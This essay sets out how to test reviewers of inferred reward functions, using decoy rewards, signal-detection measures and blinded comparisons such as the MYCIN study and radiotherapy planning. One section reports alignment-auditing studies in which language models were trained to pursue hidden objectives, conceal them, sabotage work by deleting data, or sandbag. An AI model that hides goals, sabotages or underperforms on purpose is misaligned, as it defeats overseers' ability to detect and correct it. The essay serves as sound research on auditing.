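Skalse and colleagues restate a theorem showing which changes are completely safe. In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping or a redistribution of reward among the possible outcomes of an action. For example, if a shortcut is flooded half the time, deducting 4 points when the robot meets water gives the same average reward as deducting 2 points whenever it takes the shortcut.

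Any other change reverses the order of some pair of policies, though the reversal may not matter. Raising the grass surcharge from 2 to 3 leaves route C the best, so the changed reward can serve as a control as long as all three routes are open. But it also swaps the order of A and B, so the robot would go past the pedestrian if C were closed. Values between 1.75 and 2.75 keep all three routes in the same order, which makes 2.5 a safer choice. Gleave and colleagues give a similar pair of rewards for a small grid. Both rewards favour the same path when the agent's steps are reliable, but when the agent may slip, one of them favours a detour to avoid a cliff. Organisers have to state the conditions under which a control is harmless.

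The plain Hungry-Thirsty reward is 0, 0, 1, 1. Two of the options in Muslimani and colleagues' study were 0, 0, 10, 10 and −0.5, −0.5, 10, 10, which both preserve its best policy. Agents trained on these two did about equally well, averaging 49.7 and 51.8 steps without hunger. The researchers never paired the two with each other, so the study doesn't show whether participants would have recognised them as equivalent.

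Controls work only if they look like the decoys. Inferred weights tend to be untidy, like the 1.12 and 0.69 that Chen and colleagues obtained for pilots, so a decoy with round numbers would be easy to spot. Organisers could scale all the rewards to the same overall size and give them the same number of decimal places. They could disguise a missing feature by giving it a tiny weight instead of a blank, and add a sharp-edged patch to a sound cost map where no route goes. They should also avoid using a decoy twice. In Muslimani and colleagues' study, two rewards supplied the worse option in eight of the 12 pairs, so an observant participant could have learned to recognise them. As a quick test, organisers could ask someone who knows nothing about deliveries to pick out the decoys. If that person does better than chance, the decoys differ from the controls in a way that takes no expertise to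 notice.

### Who says the decoy is wrong?

All of this assumes that the original reward is right, but nobody knows whether an inferred reward is. If couriers really treat a metre of grass as a 3-point penalty, then changing the surcharge from 2 to 3 corrects the reward, and a reviewer who correctly prefers the "decoy" is marked wrong.

A program could reject some rewards by comparing their predictions with the recorded behaviour, so there is little need for an expert to review them. For example, a surcharge of 3 near people predicts that couriers will take route A, but they take route C. Experts are needed for rewards that fit the records but fail elsewhere. Surcharges of 5 and 4 fit the records, as do the original 8 and 2, so a reviewer cannot tell from the records which pair is the decoy.

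Organisers can use only decoys with gross violations, such as a reward for driving at pedestrians, which are recognisably wrong even if the true reward is unknown. But such decoys test little more than whether the reviewer is paying attention. To include subtler faults, organisers could show candidate decoys to a separate panel of experts and keep those that all of them reject. This still excludes faults that experts tend to miss, which are the ones organisers most need to learn about.

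Synthetic tasks allow subtle decoys. Organisers write a reward, simulate couriers who follow it, and run the inference method on the simulated trips. Some of the inferred rewards will fit the trips but have high regret on other streets, and these make decoys with the kinds of error that inverse reinforcement learning produces. Organisers can calculate the regret exactly because they know the true reward. However, the expert is judging invented couriers with invented priorities, so the test can't draw on much of what makes an expert's review useful, such as knowing that a real lawn was flooded last month.

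Errors from earlier projects are more realistic, at least when they were genuine mistakes. Booth and colleagues had practitioners write rewards that are now public, and Muslimani and colleagues drew on 31 of them. But these mistakes are in hand-written rewards for a toy task, and a reviewer who follows the field may recognise them. Pan and colleagues' rewards cover more realistic tasks, but the researchers made them wrong on purpose.

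Experts can dispute even a documented error. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues treat a reward that minimises health risk as misspecified because their true goal is to keep costs down for a patient with little money. They price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and find that the safer treatment costs more overall. Many doctors would presumably defend the health-risk reward, and they would be scored as having missed a decoy. Organisers could prevent this by telling reviewers the reward's intended goal. The decoy would then be wrong by a stated standard, but the review would no longer test whether experts can tell what the goal should be.

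## How is a reviewer's ability to catch decoys measured?

Organisers need to count how many decoys and how many sound rewards each reviewer rejects. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, converts these counts into separate measures of how well the reviewer tells decoys from sound rewards and how readily the reviewer rejects rewards in general. Nobody appears to have applied it to reviewers of inferred rewards. But researchers have planted faults in manuscripts, X-ray images and language models, and their results show how much the share of faults caught depends on how the test is set up.

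### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose Ana and Ben each review 10 decoys and 10 sound rewards in random order. Ana rejects 7 decoys and 3 sound rewards. Ben rejects 9 decoys and 7 sound rewards. Ben catches more decoys but also rejects most of the sound rewards.

The theory assumes that each reward gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it is. Decoys look worse on average, but the impressions vary, so some decoys look fine and some sound rewards look bad. The reviewer rejects every reward that looks worse than a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the gap between the average decoy and the average sound reward, in standard deviations:

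d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of one half gives 0, 0.7 gives 0.524, 0.3 gives −0.524 and 0.9 gives 1.282. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. The reviewer's leaning, called the criterion, is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

It is positive for a reviewer who leans towards accepting rewards and negative for one who leans towards rejecting them.

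| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys rejected | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sound rewards rejected | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| d′ | 0.524 + 0.524 = 1.05 | 1.282 − 0.524 = 0.76 |
| c | 0 | −0.90 |

Ben catches more decoys than Ana only because he rejects more rewards of both kinds. If Ana lowered her threshold for rejection until she also rejected 7 in 10 sound rewards, she would catch about 94% of decoys.

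Twenty verdicts are too few to be sure of these results. The 95% interval for Ana's d′ runs from about −0.1 to 2.2, which includes 0, the value expected from guessing. The difference between the two reviewers could easily be due to chance.

Perfect scores need special treatment, because z(1) is infinite. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a common fix, which replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of items behind the rate. With this fix, a reviewer who correctly judges ten decoys and ten sound rewards has rates of 0.95 and 0.05 and a d′ of 3.29. With five of each, a perfect score gives a d′ of only 2.56. Organisers should therefore compare near-perfect reviewers only on tests of the same length.

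### Pairs, confidence ratings and severity

Organisers can also show a reviewer a decoy and a sound reward side by side and ask which is wrong. A tendency to reject gives no advantage, because reviewers must reject exactly one reward in each pair. Under the same assumptions, d′ is √2 times z(share correct), so Ana would pick the decoy in 77% of pairs and Ben in 70%.

The formula also converts the results of Muslimani and colleagues to d′. Practitioners chose the better of two Hungry-Thirsty rewards 65% of the time without the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a d′ of roughly 0.5, and 93% of the time with it, a d′ of about 2.1. These figures are rough because they pool 11 people of very different ability. A forced choice also doesn't measure the threshold an expert would use when judging a single reward.

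A third option is to ask reviewers for the probability that each reward is faulty. Organisers can then count hits and false alarms at several thresholds, or compute the AUROC, as Chen and colleagues did for faulty flights. In theory, the AUROC equals the share of correct answers in a forced choice, so Ana's AUROC would be 0.77.

A single d′ also does not show which decoys the reviewer missed. Suppose a reviewer rejects 30% of sound rewards, 40% of mild decoys, 60% of moderate ones and 90% of severe ones. The values of d′ are then 0.27 for mild decoys, 0.78 for moderate ones and 1.81 for severe ones. With equal numbers of the three kinds of decoy, the overall hit rate is 63%, but organisers could raise or lower it by changing the mix. A graph of hit rate against severity does not depend on the mix, and it shows how severe a fault has to be before the reviewer reliably notices it. The curve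 starts at the rejection rate for sound rewards, which have zero severity.

Plotting a reviewer's hit rate against regret and, separately, against EPIC distance would be useful, since equally harmful decoys can have very different distances. If the hit rate rises with distance but not with regret, the reviewer is probably noticing rewards that look odd, whether or not they do harm.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

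The *BMJ*, a medical journal, tested its own peer reviewers with planted errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. They read the first paper before any training, the second two to three months after some of them had been trained, and the third about six months later.

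Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) found in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* that reviewers caught an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The later averages may overstate the group's ability, because reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67).

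The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, which undermines the whole comparison between patients in a trial. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Many reviewers therefore reached the right verdict without mentioning this error. In a reward review, if only the verdict is scored, a rejection would count as a hit even if the reviewer objected to something harmless, so organisers should also ask for the reason.

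The training results show why the false-alarm rate matters. On the second paper, reviewers who had attended a one-day workshop found 2.96 major errors on average and those given a self-study package found 3.14, against 2.13 for untrained reviewers. By the third paper the differences were no longer statistically significant. Trained reviewers also recommended rejecting the second paper more often, at 84% for the workshop group and 92% for the self-study group, against 76% for the untrained group. Schroter and colleagues count this as an improvement, since every test paper deserved rejection. But the trial included no papers without planted errors, so the training may simply have made reviewers harsher. The increase in errors found suggests some real gain, though a reviewer who lists more complaints will also hit more of the planted errors. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at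 10 studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded only that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

Counting the errors reviewers report can also understate how many they notice. One reviewer in a *BMJ* test of this kind recalled, in *Times Higher Education*, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the journal wanted them. A decoy with a single alteration avoids this problem because there is only one fault to report.

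### When faults are rare

Every paper in the *BMJ* trial was faulty, and half of the rewards that Ana and Ben saw were decoys. Many experts look for faults that are much rarer. Screening in North America finds three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues first showed this in an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. When they cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

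Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. Each compared a condition with targets in 40 to 60% of trials to one with targets in 1 to 30%. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare. Their criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations, while the change in d′ was 0.13 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller, but the direction was consistent.

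Such a shift can be reasonable. Suppose Ana learns that only one reward in five is faulty, and she wants as many correct verdicts as possible. She should then reject only the rewards that look very bad, which would be 21% of the faulty ones and 3% of the sound ones. She would be right about 82 rewards in 100, compared with 70 at her old threshold. Her d′ would still be 1.05, but she would miss 79% of the faults instead of 30%.

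A hit rate from a test in which half of the rewards are decoys is weak evidence of how many faults the same person would catch in ordinary work. The d′ is more likely to carry over to that work. To get a realistic hit rate as well, organisers would have to make decoys about as rare as real faults, which they can't do precisely if they don't know how common real faults are.

Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

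Reward reviewers might even shift the other way and start to object to trivial oddities after a long run of sound rewards. When people classify items one at a time on a sliding scale, and nobody tells them whether they are right, they sometimes respond to a shortage of clear cases by counting milder ones. Caruso and colleagues describe several such experiments, in which feedback after each item reversed the shift. In their own analysis of search tasks, feedback after each trial was associated with a larger drop in willingness to report a target, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.034) and was one of 24 comparisons, so it could be chance. The classification results may apply to reward review because judging a whole reward is more like classifying an item than searching a suitcase for a gun, and nobody can give feedback on an inferred reward whose correctness is unknown.

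### Objectives planted in language models

AI safety researchers plant faults by training a language model to behave badly in some hidden way, then ask investigators to find out how. Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise with four human teams in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model exploited supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and had also learned to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model with a different base model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). Their version added film recommendations and needless decimal places to its answers.

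The investigators' task was harder than a reward reviewer's in one respect. They had no reward function to read, so they had to infer the objective from conversations, training data or the model's internal activity. *AuditBench* describes automated investigators that drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence, including some that reported flattery after reading summaries of a model that became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Someone reviewing a reward with three weights can read them and only has to judge whether they are right. The two tasks would be much more alike for a reward like the 360-million-parameter Google Maps model.

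The investigators' task was easier in another respect, because there was only one model and it did have a hidden objective, so nobody could raise a false alarm about a sound one. Later exercises included sound models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. A human auditor, working from an automated agent's reports, classified all five correctly within two hours. With so few models, the correction for perfect scores gives a d′ of only 1.64, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Investigators can do much worse on harder cases. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at first flagged all three benign models and caught only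 one of the two that hid their abilities.

The automated agent in the sabotage exercise flagged only one saboteur on its own. It had produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its averages and summaries obscured the clearest evidence. The human auditor found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Reward reviewers could have the same problem. An average over a thousand deliveries would hide a strange value on one street, so reviewers should also see the individual trips with the most surprising reward scores.

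Human investigators can be tested on each planted objective only once, because afterwards they know the answer. The same is true of a reviewer who has learned which reward was the decoy. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* avoids this problem by using AI agents, which can repeat a test without remembering earlier attempts. One agent solved the auditing game of Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel runs.

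*AuditBench* extends the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, which the researchers planted in four different ways. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made 10 guesses and succeeded if any was right, so wrong guesses carried no penalty. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool.

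The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded with 51.3% of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. It succeeded only 22.2% of the time with models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from examples and then received the stronger concealment training. An inferred reward is not trained to conceal anything, but a hit rate for reward decoys could depend just as heavily on how the organisers made them.

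### Expecting decoys

Reviewers who know that some rewards are decoys may search harder than usual. The *BMJ* reviewers knew the papers belonged to a study, and some discovered the published originals. Schroter and colleagues report that some of these reviewers assumed the papers must be good, while others realised someone had corrupted them and looked harder for errors. The researchers doubted that this affected their conclusions but did not measure the effect.

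Experiments on visual search give a better idea of what planted targets do. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of ordinary trials. For part of the session, the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, in which a T appeared either every time or half the time. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. They took 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76 to decide that there was no T, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A later experiment suggested that the feedback was not essential and that the students had simply come to expect more targets.

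A review with decoys could overestimate how well the same experts do without them. Organisers could measure the effect of expecting decoys by warning half of the reviewers about them and giving the other half ordinary instructions. If the warning changed c but not d′, it would have made reviewers more suspicious but no better at telling decoys from genuine rewards. Nobody seems to have tried this with rewards.

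Alternatively, organisers could leave decoys in every review, so that reviewers are tested under the conditions they work in. Many countries require a similar system at airports, called Threat Image Projection. Becker and colleagues describe how it adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag and tells screeners at once when they have spotted it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training. However, planted targets may not be the best use of an expert's time. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

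### From planted faults to natural ones

Becker and colleagues also tested whether the benefit extends to targets unlike the planted ones. Students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the planted trials. Detection improved mainly for the letter that was more common in those trials. Eye tracking showed that the students looked toward shapes that resembled the usual planted target, rather than inspecting more letters.

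If decoys are made by reversing signs, reviewers may learn to check the signs and score well without getting any better at noticing an arbitrary value on a street that no courier has used. Anthropic's researchers have a similar worry about their own tests, since planted behaviours may not represent those that real models develop. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training of the kind they used may leave traces that make a model easier to audit.

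Peer review provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials, whereas reviewers in the *BMJ* study found about 30% of the planted errors. However, the two studies counted different kinds of fault, and many reporting deficiencies are probably less serious than biased randomisation.

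Organisers can reduce the risk by using several kinds of decoy, including rewards inferred from simulated couriers, and reporting a separate hit rate for each. A direct test would still need errors that nobody planted. Suppose several experts review the delivery robot's reward, and a year later roadworks close route C and the robot starts to drive past pedestrians. The organisers could then check whether the experts who had objected to the penalty for driving near people had also done well on the decoys. Establishing a pattern would take many such cases, and no project seems to have collected them.

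## How does a blinded comparison with a hand-written reward work?

In a blinded comparison, reviewers judge an inferred reward alongside at least one hand-written reward and a decoy, without knowing which is which. The decoy shows whether the reviewers can recognise a bad reward. The hand-written reward shows how much the same reviewers approve of a reasonable alternative. Nobody appears to have run such a comparison on reward functions, but medical researchers have used similar designs since the 1970s to compare treatments chosen by computers with treatments chosen by people.

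### Setting up the comparison

Suppose an inference method estimates the delivery robot's weights as 0.0473 per metre travelled, 0.1012 extra per metre on grass and 0.3719 extra per metre close to a person. The organisers ask an engineer who has not seen these numbers to write a reward by hand, and the engineer chooses weights of 1, 5 and 10. The organisers also prepare a decoy with weights of 1, 2 and 3, which sends the robot past the pedestrian on route A.

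Each reviewer writes down their own trade-offs before seeing any of the rewards, because they might otherwise start from one of the printed figures. The organisers might ask how much farther the robot should go to keep off 8 m of lawn, and how much farther to avoid driving 2 m beside a pedestrian. A courier's answers of 16 m and 14 m would imply extra penalties of 2 per metre on grass and 7 per metre near people. The organisers can also compare these answers with the reviewers' verdicts. This courier's penalties are closest to those of the inferred reward, which are 2.1 and 7.9 when the penalty for distance is 1 per metre, so if the courier prefers the engineer's version, the organisers should ask why.

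Reviewers then see the three rewards in the same format, labelled with letters and randomly ordered separately for each reviewer. They first decide whether each reward is acceptable and then rank all three. A ranking alone would not show whether a reviewer found every option unacceptable, which was a weakness of the experiment in which practitioners chose between pairs of Hungry-Thirsty rewards. The engineer should not be one of the reviewers, because people recognise their own work.

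### Hiding where a reward came from

Reviewers could easily recognise the inferred reward by its untidy decimals. Dividing its weights by the first one gives 1, 2.14 and 7.86, which still look odd next to the hand-written 1, 5 and 10. Rounding them would help, but it can change what the reward favours. With a grass surcharge of 1.6, for example, route B beats route C by −36.8 to −38, but rounding the surcharge to 2 makes route C win. It is safer to make the hand-written reward untidy too, by multiplying all its weights by the same number, such as 0.0473. This gives 0.0473, 0.2365 and 0.4730, although a reviewer with a calculator could still recover the original weights.

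The organisers can avoid the problem by showing what each reward implies for a shared set of trips. They compute every trip's return g under each reward and convert it to a score from 0 for the worst trip to 100 for the best:

score(τ) = 100 × (g(τ) − g_min) / (g_max − g_min)

| Route | Inferred reward | Hand-written reward | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2 m close to a person) | 0 | 54 | 100 |
| B (8 m on grass) | 60 | 0 | 0 |
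| C (longest, no surcharges) | 100 | 100 | 50 |

This conversion removes any difference in scale. It also removes potential-based shaping if all the trips start and end in the same places and there is no discounting. A courier can judge the remaining difference between the inferred and hand-written rewards. Both rank route C highest, but they differ on whether the robot should cross the lawn or pass the pedestrian when C is closed.

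Cost maps are harder to disguise because a map of the engineer's reward has a few flat colours with sharp borders around the lawn, while a map of a reward inferred with a neural network may vary from one square metre to the next. To make the maps look more alike, the organisers can use the same colours and resolution for both and average the costs over larger blocks.

Few reviewers of cost maps seem to have had even this much protection from bias. In *Machine learning prediction-informed gaze optimization in ocular proton therapy with NTCP evaluation*, two medical physicists compared eye treatment plans using maps that showed the cost of each direction the patient might look in. They knew which plan the clinic had used and agreed on a joint verdict, so their judgement of the plans cannot be separated from their knowledge of the source or their influence on each other.

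### What masking can conceal

Masking the source of a reward can also hide its faults. For example, averaging a cost map over blocks of 100 square metres turns a penalty of 80 on one square metre into an extra 0.8 across the block. A reviewer would probably miss the penalty, although arbitrary local values are among the most likely errors in inverse reinforcement learning. The organisers could add close-ups of the places where the rewards differ most, showing the same places for every reward.

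The scores from 0 to 100 don't show how much better one trip is than another under a reward. Returns of −38, −38.1 and −38.2 become 100, 50 and 0, and so do returns of −38, −48 and −58. An agent that always takes the best route would behave the same under both rewards. But an inference method that assumes noisy choices would predict that couriers choose almost at random under the first reward and nearly always take the best route under the second.

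Masking also hides an advantage of many hand-written rewards, that people can read and correct them. An engineer who learns that the robot is too reluctant to cross grass can change the 5 to a 3, but correcting a neural network is harder. Organisers who care about this could reveal the original rewards and their sources after collecting the blinded verdicts, and record any change of mind separately.

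### Did the reviewers guess?

After the reviewers give their verdicts, the organisers can ask each one which reward came from the algorithm, how confident they are and why. With three rewards, a third of the guesses should be right by chance. If 12 reviewers each judged one set of three, about four would be expected to guess correctly by chance, and eight or more would do so only about 2% of the time.

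Even then, the display may not be the cause. A reviewer who expects algorithms to underestimate the danger to pedestrians may correctly guess the source of a reward with that flaw from the flaw itself. The reviewers' reasons can help distinguish these cases, since "nobody would choose that number" suggests a problem with the display and "it drives too close to people" suggests one with the reward. The quick test suggested for decoys also works here. If people who know nothing about deliveries can pick out the inferred reward, the display needs more work.

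A wrong guess about where a reward came from can bias a reviewer's verdict just as much as a right one. A reviewer who dislikes algorithms may mark down the engineer's reward after mistaking it for the inferred one. The organisers can check whether reviewers rated the same reward differently depending on where they thought it came from. If they did, the guess might have affected the rating, or reviewers might have guessed that a machine produced the reward because they already disliked it.

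### MYCIN before blinding

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on antibiotics, first for bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and later for meningitis. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s from the judgements of infectious disease specialists. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter on the project, describes three attempts to evaluate its advice. The researchers faced much the same difficulty as someone with an inferred reward. A patient may recover despite the wrong antibiotic or die despite the right one, so they used expert opinion as their standard.

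In the first study, five Stanford specialists reviewed 15 cases. Each ran one case through MYCIN and then read print-outs of its questions and advice for the other 14. They gave MYCIN an approval rating of just under 75%. That seemed low for an expert program, but the researchers did not know how high a rating was achievable. The researchers also saw signs that the specialists were judging the program by different, and perhaps stricter, standards than they would have applied to a colleague. The specialists complained that a print-out gave them little sense of the patient, and some objected to how long the task took.

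The second study had ten evaluators, half of them from outside Stanford. Although they received a small fee and copies of the patients' charts, some took more than a year to return their forms. The team had considerably refined MYCIN's knowledge of bacteraemia, but its approval rating was again about 75%. The evaluators knew they were assessing a computer, and one objected that it could not adequately sense how sick the patient was. The researchers had hoped that, before any clinic used MYCIN, most evaluators would approve its advice in at least 90% of cases. They began to wonder whether specialists disagreed so much that 75% was the most anyone could achieve.

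### The blinded meningitis study

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the design of the third study. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, and the researchers summarised each case up to the point of treatment. Eight people at Stanford prescribed from the summaries: five faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

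Eight evaluators at other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then assessed the prescriptions. For each case, they were to write down their own treatment before rating the ten prescriptions, which appeared in random order and a standard format. They classed each as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. With ten cases, ten prescribers and eight evaluators, this gave 800 assessments. The evaluators didn't know who the prescribers were, or that one of them was a computer program.

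| Prescriber | Share of ratings that were acceptable | Cases in which most evaluators approved (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable pathogen (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
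| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's advice was about as acceptable to outside experts as that of the five faculty specialists, scoring 65% to their average of 55.5%. Without that comparison, 65% would have looked like a failure, because the hoped-for score was 90%. The student's 30% matters just as much, because it shows that the evaluators could tell weak prescribing from strong. If the student had also scored about 60%, MYCIN's score would have meant very little. In a review of rewards, the hand-written reward takes the place of the specialists and the decoy takes the place of the student.

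MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, a difference too small to show that MYCIN was better.

The study also had a second standard, because laboratories eventually identified the cause of each infection. The two standards often gave different results. The lowest-rated faculty specialist never missed a treatable pathogen, while the highest-rated one missed one. The doctors who had treated the patients also missed none, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN's prescription did not get majority approval in three cases, and it was penicillin each time. In one of them, four evaluators had prescribed penicillin themselves, while the other four wanted a second drug until doctors had identified the organism. The evaluators were therefore partly judging how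 cautious a doctor should be, which the laboratory results could not settle.

### Why 75% minus 65% is not the effect of blinding

The 10-percentage-point drop in MYCIN's score can't be attributed to blinding alone, because the third study also covered a different disease, meningitis, and used different evaluators, deliberately difficult cases and a new rating form. The measure may also have changed. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes the earlier 75% in one place as overall approval and in another as the share of cases in which most experts approved. In the meningitis study, those two figures were 65% and 70%. The researchers suspected that evaluators were harsher on computers, but if so, blinding should have raised the score.

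The chapter makes a similar comparison when it suggests that 75% was better than Stanford faculty could generally achieve. The faculty's scores come from the meningitis study, so the same objections apply.

To measure how blinding affects reviewers' ratings, organisers would have to split the reviewers at random into two groups and show both the same rewards, but name the sources for only one group. If naming the sources lowered the ratings of the inferred reward but not the hand-written one, that would be good evidence of a bias against algorithms. If it lowered both, reviewers might be harsher when they know more.

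### Disagreements and slips

In a later analysis of the meningitis data, two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time on average. Random ratings with the same overall approval rate would have agreed about 50% of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, neither side had a two-thirds majority. The researchers could have corrected for disagreement caused by a few unusually difficult cases, some evaluators being more lenient, or rival schools of thought, but none of these explained much of it. Yu, Fagan and colleagues thought evaluators would have agreed more if the cases had been more routine. When evaluators disagree this much, scores bunch together, so it takes more cases to tell a good prescriber from a mediocre one.

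Some evaluators also contradicted themselves. In 15 assessments they rejected a treatment identical to the one they had recommended, and in 22 they rated identical treatments for the same patient differently, which together make up 4.6% of the 800 assessments. The researchers suspected that the form was partly responsible, because it showed doses as well as drugs but asked evaluators to judge only the choice of drug. Some evaluators seem to have considered the dose anyway. A reward review could have the same problem if it showed a robot's speed but asked only about its route.

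These contradictions could be detected because different prescribers often chose the same treatment. The ten prescriptions for a case contained only about four different treatments on average. Organisers of a reward review could check for similar contradictions by including the same reward twice under different letters. They should also check that the other rewards favour different behaviour, or reviewers will spend their time comparing equivalent options.

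Another weakness was that the evaluators could look ahead. The form asked for their own treatment on the first page and listed the ten prescriptions on the next. When the researchers scored the evaluators' own treatments by the other evaluators' ratings, the average was 70%, and half of the evaluators scored higher than MYCIN. The researchers suspected that the list had jogged the evaluators' memories, though some may well have been better doctors than the Stanford specialists. An online form that records a reviewer's trade-offs before it displays any rewards would prevent reviewers from looking ahead.

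High ratings for MYCIN's advice also did not prove that the numerical strengths attached to many of its rules were right. The chapter reports that Clancey and Cooper could vary those numbers widely with little effect on MYCIN's decisions in the meningitis cases.

In the third study, the researchers solved the problem of delays by asking about fewer things and using a checklist. They finished in less than half the time the slowest evaluators took in the second study.

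### Blinded comparisons in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy planning is closer to checking rewards. The planning software scores each plan on several objectives, such as a high dose to the tumour and a low dose to the spinal cord, and searches for the plan with the best weighted total. The weights work much like the delivery robot's, and doctors often disagree about them.

The best-known comparison, reported in *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2021), took place at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. Borfitz (2021), in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, reports that the hospital is believed to be the first to treat real patients with AI-made plans. For each new prostate cancer patient, an algorithm found the most similar of 99 earlier patients and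 derived a plan from theirs. A radiation therapist made another plan in the usual way. The treating oncologist then assessed both by the same criteria, without knowing which was which.

According to Temerty Medicine's *AI Outperforms Humans in Creating Cancer Treatments* (2021), the study covered 100 patients. The oncologists considered 89% of the machine's plans acceptable and preferred them to the therapists' plans in 72% of comparisons. They chose the machine's plan 83% of the time for patients whose treatment was already over, but 61% of the time when the chosen plan would be used to treat the patient. Hospital Healthcare reports a p-value of 0.02 for this difference and says the researchers could not fully explain it.

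The university's headline suggests that doctors may not always trust AI, but this is hard to reconcile with the blinding, since oncologists who cannot tell which plan a machine made have no reason to distrust that plan in particular. The blinding may have failed, the oncologists may have examined the plans more carefully when a patient was waiting, or the two groups of patients may have differed in some way that mattered. Asking the oncologists to guess the source of each plan is one way to distinguish these explanations.

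The same thing could happen with rewards. A courier ranking anonymous rewards may worry less about pedestrians than one who knows the winning reward will run on the robots next week. If organisers intend to use the result, they should tell the reviewers before the review starts.

A smaller study shows that people's stated trade-offs may not match what they later prefer. In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017), physicians used sliders to set their own balance between treating the tumour and sparing nearby organs for 22 former patients. Two weeks later, they compared each plan with the one a planning specialist had made for the patient's actual treatment, without knowing which was which. They preferred the specialist's plan in 12 cases and their own in five, with no preference in the other five. The difference was not statistically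 significant, and a second physician who compared the ten prostate cases preferred the slider-based plan in five and the specialist's in three. Still, the physicians showed no clear preference for the plans based on their own trade-offs. Organisers should therefore treat a reviewer's written trade-offs as one piece of evidence about what that person wants, and weigh them against the reviewer's verdict.

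### A study with something like decoys

Cagni, Botti and colleagues (2021), in *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment*, came closest to the full design. Their software made treatment plans by following a "wish-list" of firm limits and ranked aims, which resembles a hand-written reward. Five oncologists and four medical physicists from one Italian hospital had helped write the list. The researchers then created 20 altered lists by randomly changing the priorities of some aims, but kept the limits that protect the brainstem and spinal cord.

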